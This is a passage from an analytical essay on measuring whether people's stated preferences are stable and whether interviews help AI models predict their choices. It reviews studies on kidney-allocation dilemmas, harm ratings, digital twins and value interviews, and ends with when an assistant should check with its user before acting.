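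Low consistency suggests non-attitudes, although people who like both options about equally will also answer inconsistently. The check is cheap with paid raters. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the questions adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. But for the woman, 15 repeats would take longer than her whole interview. A team could run the full check on volunteers, give ordinary users two or three repeats each, and pool the results to find which questions get inconsistent answers.

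Another check is to reword a question without changing its meaning. For example, "Is this response helpful?" can become "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not be a fair test, because it adds a requirement. If someone's answer changes between fair versions, it probably reflects a constructed preference. The main effort is in writing the pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues allow two to four hours of skilled work for 1,000 pairs, or less than 15 seconds each, which seems far too little for a task so easy to get wrong.

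Reversing the order of the options takes almost no work. A team can ask half its users "court reports or foreign news?" and the other half "foreign news or court reports?" to see whether people in general favour one position. To learn whether a particular user does, the team has to ask her both ways. If she picks whichever option comes first both times, she is probably saving effort. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no tendency to choose the first or second of two written replies, but *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) warns of a bias towards the more recent clip when people compare audio. This check is therefore more important for a chatbot that reads its options aloud than for one that displays them.

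The team can also try new cases that test the same value. If the woman wants gossip only when it bears on public office, she should accept a story about a minister's affair with a lobbyist and refuse one about a film star's divorce. If she refuses both, she may have no steady view about gossip, she may have a finer rule than the one on record, or the team may have wrongly assumed she would see the minister's affair as a public matter. Asking her why will often show which explanation is right. These cases take the most thought to design, but they waste the least of her time because each one also helps the assistant learn what she likes.

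It is best to change one thing at a time when repeating a question. If the second question comes a week later, in new words and with the options reversed, a different answer won't show which of the three changes mattered.

### Kidney choices over two weeks

The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues was an unusually thorough version of the first check. People took part in up to ten sessions, and in each they made 60 choices between two invented patients. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, three meant to be easy and three hard. In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years, had an elderly relative to support, was underweight and would be able to work 20 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years of life, had waited 3 years, had no elderly relative to support, was obese and would be able to work 40 hours a week.

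The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. For each repeated pair, they counted how often a person chose the option they picked less often overall. This happened at most 1% of the time on the easy pairs. The paper's summary gives a rate of about 10–18% for the controversial pairs, but the averages listed for individual pairs range from 10% to 14%. In the second study, only five of the 52 people answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

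This way of counting understates how often people change their answers. Someone who chooses patient A in 8 sessions out of 10 counts as 20% unstable, but the answers from two of those sessions picked at random differ 36% of the time. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that two answers to the same controversial pair differed about one time in five. The researchers also shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats, which may have caused some of the changes.

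Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for the pair described above. In the second study they also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

Difficulty better explains why answers change. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and used them to score each patient's priority. People changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close. This is partly circular, because the repeated answers helped to determine the weights, so someone who split evenly on a pair would tend to get close scores for it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, avoids this problem by fitting the weights to other questions, and it reports the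 same link.

Close calls get the least stable answers, which is a problem for a chatbot that picks its questions by expected information. The most informative questions are often close calls, because they show where one consideration starts to outweigh another. Some people may also be indifferent between the two patients and pick one arbitrarily each time, so their answers would vary even though their way of deciding stayed the same.

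### Did people change how they decided?

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions matched about 80% of the time for two models of the same person and about 74% of the time for models of two different people. Sixty answers can't determine a person's rule exactly, so the researchers also simulated people who always followed a fixed rule. For two models of the same simulated person, the predictions matched about 88% of the time. The researchers conclude that real people's way of deciding changed between sessions.

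The comparison is a little unfair because real people make mistakes. If someone's weights never change but they sometimes pick the wrong patient, the models fitted to their choices will also disagree more than those fitted to the error-free simulations. Simulated people who make mistakes about as often as the participants would be a better comparison.

Keswani and colleagues found stronger evidence in 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Random slips would cause the same amount of disagreement whatever the gap, so some people probably did change how they decided. But the correlation was only −0.12, which means the time between sessions explains very little of the disagreement.

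On average, people in this study changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent when one patient was ahead on seven of the eight features, and less so when the features were evenly split. The rates for the public may be higher, because only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks came back often enough for the analysis, and they may be more conscientious than the rest.

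Choices between chatbot replies may be even less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a retest in which ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They stuck to their first choice 74% of the time when they had called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With so few people, that difference could easily be chance. Even so, the researchers tested their prediction model only on the 291 of 821 judgments that expressed a strong preference. That gives a cleaner test, but an assistant also has to act when its user has only a slight preference.

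### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues sort people's answers into four types and propose a different treatment for each. They suggest leaving out non-attitudes or giving them little weight. They recommend better questions and cautious interpretation for constructed preferences, and clearer instructions or more careful raters for measurement artifacts, which come from confusion about the task. Only genuine preferences, they argue, should be used directly to train a model.

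To see how these types occur in practice, the researchers searched PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot replies. In 136 of 683 pairs of similar exchanges scored by the same person, the scores were at least 15 points apart. In more than half of the 136, the replies weren't identical, so the person may have had good reason to score them differently. The researchers then read and classified the 44 of the 136 pairs that had the same message, reply and chatbot model.

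| Type | Cases | Example, with one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

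The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores disagreed, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are. The figure would be the same if another thousand greetings had received steady scores.

It is also weak evidence about values. All 25 non-attitudes involved small talk or questions of fact, and none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or creative tasks was a non-attitude. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers called something a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any preference that the scores might express. They also didn't require the rest of the conversation to match, which could justify different scores for the same reply. For example, "How can I help you today?" may deserve 100 at the start of a conversation but 10 after the chatbot has just ignored a question.

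### Rewording a request

The rewording check used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of the comparisons, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical terms.

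Those two ratings are hard to defend together, but the pairs are less equivalent than the analysis assumes. On average, people rated the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second, perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms. Another pair was about finding weaknesses in an app, but only one of the requests included the words "without exploiting them". By the researchers' own criteria, a stated wish to avoid harm should make a request less harmful. The third pair, two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, seems the most innocuous, and only 5% of people rated those requests more than 30 points apart. One researcher judged which pairs were equivalent, and a second opinion would have been useful.

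Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey of 15 people with reworded questions. Two participants (about 13%) changed at least one rating by 15 points or more. The survey is a useful pilot, but the experiments described earlier, which deliberately changed the wording of questions, are better evidence that wording matters.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, but the figures in their appendix give 11%. They drew panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters. When the panels came only from the less consistent half, 11 verdicts flipped. The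 18.6% appears to come from adding the 17 and the 11, although only the 17 came from removing inconsistent raters.

Some of the 17 flips may also be due to chance. Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, for which a panel of five could easily reach either verdict. It would help to know how many verdicts flip when the team removes a random half of the raters.

A more serious problem is what "inconsistent" means here, because nobody in this dataset rated the same request twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

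inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random.

A value well below 1 means that the person gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme. But the requests on each theme range from innocent to dangerous by design. Suppose two people rate five requests about self-harm, starting with a worried parent's question and ending with a plain request for methods. The first person rates them 90, 92, 95, 90 and 93, while the second rates them 10, 35, 60, 80 and 95. The first would probably count as far more consistent, although the second has paid more attention to what each request was for.

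This could also explain why the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. The researchers take this difference as a sign that unstable judgments lean towards leniency. In the example, the first person averages 92 and the second 56 only because the second recognises that some requests on an alarming subject are harmless. The analysis would be more convincing if people had rated the same requests more than once.

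### Would a better model of noise be enough?

One objection to sorting answers into types is that statistical models can already account for answers that change. A model can include an error rate for each person, a difficulty for each question, and terms for wording and order. If a user picks court reports over foreign news 75% of the time, the model would treat this as a modest preference, and sorting the answers into types may add nothing.

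Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, where the 75% may accurately reflect how often each consideration comes to mind. But they reply that non-attitudes and confusion about the task need different remedies, which extra parameters don't provide. They add that the inconsistency in their data leans in one direction, which ordinary noise models handle poorly. This second point is weaker because it depends on their measure of inconsistency.

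The first point is right, as a small example shows. Suppose three people each choose court reports in half of their comparisons with foreign news. One always picks the headline on the left. Another is torn, because she thinks she ought to follow foreign affairs but finds them depressing. The third has never thought about it and doesn't care. A model with a term for position will identify the first person but can't distinguish the other two, because their choices are the same. Yet the torn person might be glad to talk it through, while the indifferent one would prefer the chatbot to stop asking. A "no view" button or a question about reasons would distinguish them, so the team has to collect different evidence as well as fit a better model.

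### Noise or a change of mind

People also change their answers because they have changed their minds. Suppose two readers each choose between long analysis (A) and short updates (U) in ten sessions. One answers AAAAAUUUUU and the other answers AUAUUAUAAU. Both count as 50% stable on Boerstler's measure, which ignores order, but the first reader probably changed her mind halfway through. If five As and five Us were arranged at random, all of one kind would come before all of the other less than 1% of the time. To tell the two readers apart, a team needs to repeat the question several times and record the date of each answer.

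Repeating some questions within a session also helps, because few people change their values in twenty minutes. A rough estimate of lasting change is then

change over time = share of answers that differ between sessions − share that differ within a session.

If 12% of answers differ within a session and 20% differ a month apart, roughly 8 additional percentage points need another explanation. A passing mood could account for some of them. People may also remember an answer from earlier in the same session, which would make the 12% too low.

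In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed everyday preferences for longer, surveying 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again at the next survey. The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This happened after 17.5% of the 470 events they analysed. With a one-point threshold, the figure was 69.6%.

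The events may not have caused the changes that followed them. The researchers left out plans that people had cancelled or delayed, so there is no baseline for how many ratings would have changed anyway. The surveys did record which plans fell through, so a comparison should be possible. If ratings changed just as much after a cancelled holiday as after a real one, the 17.5% would mostly reflect noise.

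An answer can also change for the better. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports that one rater scored some of the same images again after six months. The two sets of scores agreed only moderately, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers infer from the images whose scores changed that the rater had become more sensitive to errors in what the images represented. This evidence comes from only one person, and the second batch was smaller, which may have made careful scoring easier. But if the researchers are right, averaging the two scores would give a worse record than keeping the later one.

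An assistant also has to notice when a user's preferences change. Li, Paranjape and colleagues built simulated conversations lasting six months, in which users mention events such as a promotion but don't say how their preferences have changed. A model then has to pick the reply that suits the user now. On 200 questions, when given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra was right 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores to 49% and 69%.

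The software determined how each simulated user had changed. A real promotion might not affect what someone likes to read, which is another reason to ask. If the woman mentions that she has started a job at a law firm, the assistant can ask whether she still wants court reports in the morning or now gets enough of them at work.

### Why a stable answer may not be a considered one

Someone who repeats a slogan can pass a retest without having thought about the question. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable among people whose choices depended on more features of the patients, and among those who took longer to answer. Someone who weighs many features can easily weigh them a little differently the next day. The most stable participants started with fairly simple rules, which became simpler over the sessions.

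Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for this. People may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case the later answers are better evidence of their considered values. Or they may have grown tired and stopped reading most of the details, in which case the earlier answers are better. The choices fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons.

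Reflection can also make someone fail a retest. If a participant realises in the fourth session that favouring years of life gained almost always puts older patients last, his later answers will differ from his earlier ones. A system that scores him only on consistency will rank him below someone who never noticed the problem.

### What to do with an unstable answer

The right treatment depends on why the answer changed, which the team may have to find out by asking.

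| Treatment | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the answer | The person misread the question or wasn't paying attention | A real view disappears along with the mistake |
| Give it less weight | Many people answered and the team needs an average | People who deliberate count for less |
| Ask again | The decision matters and the person is willing | Repeated asking makes people pick a side to end it |
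| Store it with its context | The answer depends on the day, the wording or the situation | The assistant may not recognise the situation next time |
| Leave it open | The person is torn or has no view | The assistant still has to do something |

In the example of the judge's private life, the assistant could show the woman both of her answers and ask why they differ. Perhaps just before she said yes, she had read about a judge who ruled in favour of his lover's company. In that case her answers are compatible, and the assistant should record that she doesn't want stories about judges' private lives unless they might have affected a ruling. If she doesn't know why her answers differ, the assistant should record that instead. It could then show her such a story now and then, since she can easily skip it. An unsettled answer about who gets a kidney should go to a person or a committee, because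 the patients can't avoid the result.

When a model is trained on many people's answers, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each answer by how consistent the person was. A weight of 0 drops the answer, and a weight of 0.5 halves its influence. They say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting improves the trained model. People who contradict themselves are hard to predict, so either method will tend to make the remaining answers easier to predict, but that may only mean that the team has removed those people.

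People who answer inconsistently may also hold different views from those who answer consistently. Filtering for consistency would favour quick answers and simple rules in the kidney study, and stricter raters in the harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and similar traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter might not remove any particular social group, but it could still remove a particular opinion. Li, Mire and colleagues found that people who had experienced more abuse online tended to rate requests as more harmful, and they treat such disagreement as information about how different people understand harm.

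A team that wants to filter should therefore measure consistency by asking the same questions again, and remove individual answers rather than respondents, because someone who wavers over technical questions about reactors may have firm views about cruelty to animals. Before discarding anything, it should compare the people whose answers it would remove with everyone else, using questions that both groups answer consistently. If the first group is more lenient on those questions too, the filter is changing the result by excluding a point of view. The team should then keep that group's consistent answers and publish the result with and without the filter.

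## Testing whether the answers predict what people choose

Even if the woman's answers are consistent and carefully recorded, the team still has to find out whether they predict her choices. The usual test uses held-out choices, which the person makes but the predictor model never sees. After the interview, the woman might choose one headline from each of 50 pairs while the assistant predicts her choices from the transcript. If 30 predictions match, its accuracy is 0.60. Whether that is good depends on how well she could predict her own choices and how well someone could predict them without the interview.

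### What to compare a score with

Suppose the woman sees the same 50 pairs two weeks later and gives the same answer to 40 of them. Her retest consistency is 0.80. Researchers often divide a predictor's accuracy by this figure:

0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

A company could then advertise an assistant that predicts her choices 75% as well as she does. But suppose that guessing whatever most other users chose would have been right for 29 of the 50 pairs. This majority baseline has an accuracy of 0.58, and

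0.58 / 0.80 = 0.725.

So nearly all of the 75% comes from knowing what people in general like. It is more useful to calculate how much of the gap between the baseline and her own consistency the predictor closes:

(0.60 − 0.58) / (0.80 − 0.58) = 0.09.

Even that 9% rests on a single headline, which could easily be luck.

The team should also run the same model with no information about her. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people tend to choose, so a model may score 0.60 with or without the transcript. In that case, the interview would have added nothing to the prediction, even if both scores beat the majority baseline.

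Retest consistency is a useful benchmark, but a predictor can score higher. If someone gives her usual answer 90% of the time, two of her answers will match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A predictor that always gave her usual answer would be right 90% of the time. A score slightly above retest consistency therefore isn't necessarily a mistake.

### A two-hour interview and a national survey

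The best evidence that interviews help comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised with newer models. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a script about their lives and their views on society, and asked its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and answered them again two weeks later.

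The researchers compared every survey question with every interview question (54,694 pairings) and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar. Claude Opus 5.5 then read each participant's transcript and predicted their answers to the remaining 150 survey questions.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
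| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

Dividing by retest consistency would give the interview a score of 87%, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75%. The last column gives a lower but still impressive result: the interview closed half the gap between the most common answer and retest consistency, so the model was using something specific to each person.

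Much of this benefit remained when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each two-hour interview's transcript: accuracy fell only to 67.1%. They estimate that participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during the interviews, and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Some of the success therefore came from inferring people's circumstances, which is easier than inferring their values. The interviews did best on subjects such as background and work, but people's other survey answers predicted their attitudes better.

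Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. Another co-founded a second simulation company. The team designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, and they report the comparisons that make their results look smaller.

### A one-hour interview and 25 dilemmas

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested something closer to considered values. A chatbot asked 46 adults ten questions about matters such as their fears, their priorities and how they handle conflicting values, followed by three to five questions based on their answers. The participants then faced 25 everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, such as what to do about a friend who keeps cancelling plans or whether to release a suspect when the evidence is thin. Most had three or four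 options. GPT-5 then predicted each person's answers.

| What GPT-5 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.392 |
| The ten main questions and answers | 0.395 |
| The full interview | 0.400 |
| The interviewer's summary | 0.388 |
| *For comparison: the other participants' most common answer* | 0.407 |

The full hour-long interview made no measurable difference to how well the model predicted people's choices. Its advantage over no information had a 95% confidence interval of −2.4 to +4.1 percentage points, so the study could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one. A second model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, did no better with the interview than without it.

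The sample was small, and most participants were in their twenties. The researchers adapted the dilemmas from published experiments, so nobody knows how other people would answer these versions or how steady the answers are. Most importantly, the researchers didn't retest participants, so we can't tell how many of the errors any interview could have prevented.

The only evidence on consistency comes from five pairs of dilemmas, each posing roughly the same trade-off in two forms. Participants took the same side in both versions 33% of the time. Under the researchers' scoring, random answers would have matched about 29% of the time. Perhaps many participants had no settled view for GPT-5 to predict. But the versions also differed in ways that could reasonably change someone's answer. In one pair about sharing a reward, only the second version included the option of giving it to charity, and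 the researchers scored anyone who chose that option as inconsistent. Repeating the same 25 dilemmas two weeks later would have tested consistency much better.

### Looking for the missing evidence

Su and colleagues also tried to find out why the predictions failed. They had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas, along with the transcripts and the correct answers.

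| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The transcript had nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the other options | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 overlooked a relevant passage | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 failed to combine passages from different answers | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 found the right passage but drew the wrong conclusion | 6.8% |

If the audit is right, a better predictor would therefore not have helped much. When a model from another company labeled the same errors, the first figure was 90.5%, but no person checked either set of labels.

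A transcript could be counted in the 85% either because the person had said nothing relevant or because what they said favored the wrong prediction. The audit didn't count a passage if it supported the wrong prediction as strongly as the person's real choice.

A second audit suggests that the latter possibility is important. This time the auditor saw only the transcripts and the dilemmas, not the answers or predictions. It found relevant evidence in 52% of cases, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only 9 of 782. Where there was evidence, following it would have predicted the person's choice 35% of the time, while choosing the majority answer would have been right in 48% of the same cases.

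The interviews did contain information about personality. GPT-5 could identify a participant's self-reported personality type within two guesses 33% of the time from the main questions alone, and 54% of the time when it also read the follow-ups. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit traits, not the policies people use to decide. That fits their results, but it assumes that people have such policies, and only a retest could support that assumption.

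### Adaptive and fixed questions

In the dilemma study, GPT-5 predicted people's answers about as accurately from fixed follow-up questions as from ones the chatbot adapted to each person. Among the 26 participants who answered both kinds, its accuracy was 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones, a difference of one answer in about 125. One of the four fixed questions asked participants to name a rule they usually follow and describe a time they broke it. The fixed questions produced shorter transcripts, which should have put them at a disadvantage, but participants answered them after the dilemmas, which may have brought relevant experiences to mind.

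A larger trial avoids that problem. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) registered their plan in advance and interviewed homeowners about buying windows and doors. They randomly assigned 139 people to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions and 154 to fixed questions on the same topics. Professional interviewers talked to another 24 people, recruited separately.

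| | AI interviewer | Fixed questions | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per person | 952 | 609 | 1,404 |
| Distinct customer needs found for about $5,000 | 238 | 188 | 109 |
| Accuracy of predicted ratings | 0.743 | 0.742 | Not tested |
| Agreement with the person's rankings | 0.345 | 0.344 | Not tested |

The last two rows cover "digital twins", models that use one person's data to predict that person's answers. The twins predicted how people would rate the company's advertisements and rank its marketing claims. Ranking agreement runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The ratings score looks high partly because it gives credit for close answers. On a five-point scale, answering 3 every time scores at least 0.5.

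The AI interviewer was better at finding out what customers wanted, but the extra material it gathered didn't improve the predictions. Twins with interview data did somewhat better than twins with only demographic details, whose ratings scored about 0.73. The twins with interview data also had the person's answers to questionnaires on subjects such as thrift, so the interviews may not account for all of the improvement.

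Adding one similar response helped much more. Giving a twin someone's rating of one commercial, and the reason for it, improved the twin's ratings of the other. Across mailers and commercials, the score rose from 0.743 to 0.787. Rankings didn't improve significantly. A designer with two minutes left in an interview should probably ask about a case like the ones the assistant will handle, even if an open-ended follow-up would make a better conversation.

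### Twins that resemble everyone

Detailed questionnaires can also add little predictive accuracy. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic details and 0.734 for one given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

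Accuracy can miss some of what a twin has learned, so Peng and colleagues also measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for twins given only demographic details, so the 500 answers helped the model tell people apart only slightly. On average, the twins' answers were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the people they represented than to those people's own answers.

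An earlier evaluation of the same kind of twin had reported much better results, with accuracy close to 90% of retest consistency. When Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reconstructed that evaluation in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, the twins reached 89.0%, but predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 92.6%. The average also beat the language models in the three other datasets they examined.

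This could be because people's departures from the average are mostly noise. To check, Ahn and colleagues used questions that people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation around the average answers was stable, so most of it was not noise. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes coriander less. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the twin, which was based on a long general description of the person, recovered about 10%.

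### Why a trade-off is harder to predict than an opinion

In Ahn and colleagues' data, the twins recovered about 24% of the stable, question-specific differences on ten questions about people's support for policies, and less than 1% on 29 other questions. Political opinions tend to go together, so if someone says that they distrust the police and vote for a left-wing party, a model can make a fair guess about their views on prison sentences. But Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others, so whether the model has been given something closely related to the question probably matters more than whether the question is political.

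Dilemmas are also a problem because people usually care about both sides. Suppose a man tells an interviewer that honesty and loyalty to his friends both matter a great deal to him. He is sincere and accurate, but he hasn't said which matters more, and he has to decide that when he is later asked whether he would report a friend for fiddling expenses. His choice may depend on the amount of money, whether the friend has children, and who would get the blame. Another hour of discussing why honesty matters to him might not bring up any of these.

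The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation. Park and colleagues used interviews twice as long as Su's, an established survey, a newer model and over twenty times as many people. Their result on the survey is compatible with Su's on the dilemmas, but a single study that asked the same people both kinds of question, and retested them on each, would be far more informative.

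Su and colleagues recommend asking about specific past decisions structured like the ones the assistant will face. Their fixed follow-ups already did some of this without improving the predictions, so the questions may have to match the predicted decisions very closely. For the retired teacher who wants help giving away his savings, that would mean asking him to divide real sums between named charities rather than asking whether he is generous.

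### When the choice has consequences

People may still choose differently when nothing depends on their answer than when something does. *What we say and what we do*, a study of real and hypothetical moral choices, opens with Bertrand Russell's remark that people have one morality "which we preach but do not practice" and another that they practise but seldom preach. Small changes to an imaginary case can also change the answer. *Virtual Morality* notes that most people approve of switching a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker instead of five, but disapprove of pushing a man off a bridge to stop it.

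*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes research on two questions that are easy to confuse: whether people respond similarly in hypothetical and real situations, and how well someone's survey answers predict what that person does. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would give £20 to a malaria charity, and 60 do when offered the chance. The survey matched the total, but if 36 of the donors had said yes and 24 had said no, then 60% of those who said yes gave, as did 60% of those who said no. The answers were therefore useless for predicting who would give. An assistant acting for one person needs to predict that person's choices.

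In an incentive-aligned task, the answers have real consequences. A team could give the teacher ten choices about where to send £20, and tell him beforehand that it will carry out one of them, picked at random. Any choice could be the one carried out, so he has a reason to take all ten seriously. But he may choose differently with £20 of someone else's money than with a year's savings, and he may be more generous when he knows that researchers are watching.

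Park and colleagues included five games played for real money, in which people made choices such as how much to share with a stranger. They measured accuracy by the average distance between predicted and actual choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.39 |
| The average choice for each game | 0.28 |
| Model with demographic details | 0.27 |
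| Model with the interview | 0.28 |
| Model with the interview and survey | 0.29 |
| The person's own choices two weeks apart | 0.21 |

People's earlier choices predicted their later ones better than the average did, so individuals differed in consistent ways that two hours of conversation didn't reveal. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out people's self-image and stated values, but not how they act when money or reputation is involved. Some of the error may also come from the model, which tended to predict that players would maximise their earnings.

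The same games show why a baseline has to suit the score. Models trained on other participants' choices reduced the error to about 0.24, but only by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. The 0.28 baseline was too easy to beat because it came from guessing the mean, and when the score is average distance, the best single guess is the median.

Later behaviour also provides real choices, but the assistant influences the behaviour it observes. If it predicts that the woman has no interest in football and leaves football out of her feed, she can't show that it was wrong by choosing a football story. A team could fill two of the twenty places each day with stories picked at random and score the assistant's predictions on those stories.

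The team can also ask about regret. A month after a donation, the assistant could ask the teacher whether he would make the same choice again, given only what he knew then, since a sound decision can turn out badly. The team should also ask about donations he chose himself, because people regret their own decisions too, and find out exactly what he regrets. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, the pattern of regret suggested that people objected more to actions they hadn't authorised than to incorrect results. The teacher might think the assistant picked an excellent charity and still be angry that it sent the money without his permission.

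### Correct predictions of unwanted choices

A person may not endorse a choice they made, even if it was real and had consequences. Suppose a team tests two assistants on 100 stories. The woman opens 50 of them, including 20 about the celebrity divorce. Afterwards, she goes through the list and says she wants to see the other 30 in future, but not the 20 about the divorce.

| | Matches what she opened | Matches what she wants |
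|---|---|---|
| Assistant that predicts every click | 100% | 80% |
| Assistant that leaves out the divorce stories | 80% | 100% |

A team that scores only clicks will choose the first assistant. Adding her verdict as a second target solves this in the example, but the team has to test whether that verdict is stable and whether it depends on how the question is worded, as with any other answer.

The wrong predictions in the dilemma study came from the model's habits, so they don't show what someone would do at their best. When GPT-5 was wrong, it tended to pick the responsible, harmonious option. For example, it predicted that people would talk things through with a friend who keeps cancelling, but some of them chose to withdraw. Peng and colleagues also observed that twins tended to give more socially desirable answers than people did. A user may well approve of such a prediction because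 it is flattering, even though they may have good reasons for giving up on that friend.

A correct prediction also doesn't reveal why someone made a choice. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises labelling people who intervene in moral dilemmas as utilitarian (aiming for the best overall result) and people who do nothing as followers of moral rules. Someone in a trolley dilemma might leave the switch alone because he froze. An assistant that recorded his inaction as a moral principle could then apply that principle to his medical instructions.

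### What an assistant should decide alone

Su and colleagues conclude that agents built from interviews like theirs shouldn't make value-laden choices without checking with the person. At an accuracy of 0.40, an assistant would have chosen differently from its user in six out of ten dilemmas.

A longer history with a user may not solve the problem. One of the researchers asked an assistant that remembered months of their conversations to predict their answers. It scored 0.388, compared with 0.628 for GPT-5 with the interview and 0.500 with no information. The test covered only one person, and the assistant had also seen the study's materials, so the result is only a reason to test such assistants before trusting them.

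A simple calculation helps to decide when checking is worthwhile. Let a be the chance that the prediction is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and k the cost of asking. Acting without asking makes sense when

(1 − a) × L < k.

For a news story, suppose a is 0.7, skipping an unwanted story takes 5 seconds, and answering a question takes 10. The expected loss from not asking is 1.5 seconds, which is less than the time needed to answer, so the assistant should show the story. Now suppose the teacher would pay £100 to undo a donation to the wrong charity. If a is 0.6, the expected loss from not asking is £40, far more than a minute of his time is worth. Even if a were 0.95, the expected loss would be £5, and the assistant would still have to ask.

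The value of a has to come from decisions of the same kind, because an assistant that is right about 95% of grocery orders and 40% of moral dilemmas could still have a high average. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the teacher might object to the assistant acting without his permission, even if it chose exactly as he would have.

Some researchers treat handing such decisions to a language model as harmful in itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, lists delegating decisions about relationships, careers or ethics among patterns that can disempower users. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to make major life decisions, such as whether to quit a job, after a single message. The reasoning is that people have less agency when they are no longer the source of their own actions.

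That seems right for a hasty question about a job, but people can also have good reasons to hand over decisions. The teacher might think carefully, decide to split his donations equally between causes near and far, and tell the assistant not to ask again. The assistant would then be carrying out his decision. It would be different if he had never settled the question and the assistant inferred an answer from his remarks about the food bank.

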